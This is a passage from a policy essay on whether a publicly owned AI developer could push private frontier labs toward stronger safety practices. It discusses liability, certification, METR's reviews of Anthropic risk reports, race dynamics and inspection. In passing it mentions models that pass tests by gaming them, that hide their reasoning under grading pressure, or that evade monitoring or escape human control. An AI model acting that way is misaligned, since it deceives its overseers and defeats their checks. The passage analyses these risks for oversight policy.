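Congress might override the state laws. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have displaced large parts of them and might have been no better than passing nothing. A different federal law could let a regulator require any precaution that a public developer had shown to be practical.

Legislators could also reward companies for following a public developer's good example. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection would add to the "legal cost avoided" in the matching condition, so more precautions would be worth taking.

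Ball expects the practices that frontier firms adopt to become a benchmark for others, and a public developer at the frontier could help set it. He also notes that companies may break antitrust law if they share safety methods directly, so they need an intermediary, which could be a public body. But certification would weaken a public yardstick, because an injured person could no longer cite the public developer's better practice against a certified company in the lawsuits that certification protects it from. Certifiers would have to keep raising their standard to make up for this.

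### Reading a developer's safety record

All of these rules work better if somebody can measure how safe a developer is. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how difficult that is. Anthropic had concluded that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, created only a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

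A public developer two years behind the frontier would be low-risk even if it took few precautions, because its models would be limited. Its clean record would therefore be little evidence that the same precautions would be enough for a more capable model, which is a serious problem for a public yardstick. To compare the care that two developers take, an inspector needs models of similar ability or some way to adjust for the difference.

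The published documents can also give the wrong impression. METR's reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whose examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions.

Secrecy caused more trouble the next month. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. A public developer would have the same reason for secrecy, and a government would also worry about foreign spies.

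Inspectors with access similar to an employee's at both public and private developers could compare their practices without publishing the details, although the public would have to take the inspectors' word for some of the results. Anthropic has started to give a METR team this kind of access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The thresholds that companies use to judge danger also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from automated research was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are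 improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for this threshold are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies' claims are ready for auditing. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's tests because it learned to pass them in training.

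An inspector who doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe can still check actions, such as whether a company ran a test or monitored the AI agents its staff use. The fact that actions can be checked is also the best reply to the objection that a public developer would lag too far behind private ones to matter. Vincent and colleagues argue that even a public model that can't compete for customers may help develop standards. A public developer may be able to use an older model to show that a method for logging and reviewing an agent's actions works and what it costs, but not whether a much more capable agent would learn to evade it.

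Someone also has to evaluate the public developer. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money. A government agency that inspected a government laboratory would come close to failing this test, since both would have the same owner. Evidence from American power plants and hospitals suggests regulators may be less likely to fine public bodies than private ones.

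Outsiders can still discipline a publicly owned firm. The TVA needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to restart its reactors, and none restarted for years. A law could give an AI regulator the same power over the public developer and let outside evaluators publish their own conclusions. If several governments owned the developer, each could also send inspectors.

### Another runner in the race

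Anthropic's history also shows how a careful newcomer can speed up AI development. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also quoted the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei considers the spending ordinary business.

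If a careful company can influence others only from the frontier, it has to move about as fast as they do. Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests that a careful team lowers the danger when it replaces a reckless one but does little when it joins the race as an additional competitor, as Anthropic did while OpenAI continued.

A new public developer would probably also add a competitor. It would hire many of its engineers from existing companies, and those most willing to accept lower pay for the sake of safety might come from the most careful companies, which could then become less careful. Taking over an existing developer would avoid adding a competitor, but the companies most willing to sell to a safety-minded government may not be the reckless ones.

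Competitors sometimes slow down at about the same time. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. This shows that companies can give up some speed for safety even in a race, but not that either was following the other, since the same incidents gave both a reason to act. A public developer could make such a slowdown easier to sustain by joining it and letting inspectors confirm this, because neither company would then have to worry about losing ground to it.

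Foreign developers may keep going even if American ones hold back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its skill at hacking. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

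Suppose a public developer holds back a model for a year, and a foreign developer releases an equally capable one after seven months. The last five months of the delay would achieve little, but the first seven could be valuable if the public developer lets banks, hospitals and software companies use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have anything similar.

A government can put more direct pressure on foreign developers through their customers and suppliers. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes denying advanced chips to countries whose regulation of frontier AI does not pass international inspection. Either measure could give foreign developers a reason to meet safety standards, but neither could recall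 a model that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the state could take over

A private developer has little reason to fear replacement unless a government can afford to replace it. In November 2026, Anthropic alone was worth roughly a thousand times what the TVA and its local partners paid for Tennessee Electric Power and its affiliate, after adjusting for inflation.

Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely, partly because the American government has had little interest in large state-run projects for decades. The Defense Production Act, which the government might use to direct AI companies, mainly lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

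Building a rival service would be cheaper than buying the companies, but it would take years and might fail. Narrower threats are more believable. A government could move its own work to the public developer, so a private company would lose one large customer. It could also withhold something the company needs. For example, Belfield suggests allowing developers to accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model only if they submit to oversight.

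The chip rule would not require a public developer, but officials might hesitate to enforce it against companies the country depended on. If there were a capable public developer, they could refuse a careless company without the country losing access to frontier AI.

Governments can also use their power to weaken precautions. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or blacklist Anthropic unless the company dropped its limits on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Amodei counts the dispute among the sacrifices the company has made for safety. If the government had owned the developer, it could have ordered the change.

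If private companies had to copy whatever the public developer did, officials who controlled the developer could loosen the whole industry's rules without passing a law. This is the most worrying form of the objection that public AI would concentrate power. The legal duty should therefore set a minimum and leave private companies free to be stricter. The public developer's own safety rules should be in legislation, so that the department that wants to use its models can't change the rules.

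### What private developers would match

Whether a private developer matches a practice will depend mainly on what the practice costs and whether outsiders can see it:

| Type of practice | Examples | When private developers are likely to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and visible | Publishing a safety framework, inviting an outside review | When a respected rival does it or a government asks |
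| Costly and visible | Holding back a dangerous model, strict filters for biology questions | When the same rule binds serious rivals, or lost sales and legal costs exceed the cost of the practice |
| Costly and hidden | Monitoring AI agents inside the company, keeping certain data out of training | When inspectors can check it and a regulator can punish its absence |

Practices that are easy to adopt and easy for outsiders to see have already spread among private companies, so a public developer could probably start others, even if its models were less advanced than the best private ones. Getting companies to copy the substance of a practice would be harder. They would answer a general statement of principles with general statements of their own. If the public developer instead published a dated list of the tests it had run, with the results and the people responsible, readers could quickly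 see which items a private company had left out.

A company that matches a public developer's costly and visible practices can lose business to one that doesn't. Amodei says Anthropic keeps strong biological safeguards because its trials produced worrying results and it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. Suppose filters like these turn away enough legitimate researchers to cost a company $500 million a year, $400 million of which goes to competitors without them. If a law required the filters everywhere, those researchers could not switch to a less strict competitor, and the company might lose only $100 million. A public developer could provide evidence for such a law by publishing how many harmless requests its filters refused, how many dangerous ones they caught, and what they cost to run. The law would still have to cover every developer whose models could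 do similar harm.

Private developers would find it harder to match a public developer that holds back a whole model, because they would give up more and the first company to release may keep its lead. They are most likely to hold back for a short, fixed period, when they can all see a specific danger and can check that the others are waiting. If only the public developer paused, with no set end date, they would have little reason to stop.

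Costly and hidden practices are the least likely to spread by example. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed several lapses that outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of finding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists them, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading put pressure on models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

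A company can go for months without a precaution it believes it has. Ensuring that private developers match a public one's precautions therefore requires inspectors with employee-like access, a duty to report lapses, and heavier penalties for hiding a lapse than for admitting one. A public developer could train those inspectors and publish its own lapses, which would give them some idea of how many to expect. They would then have reason to question a private company of similar size that reported none.
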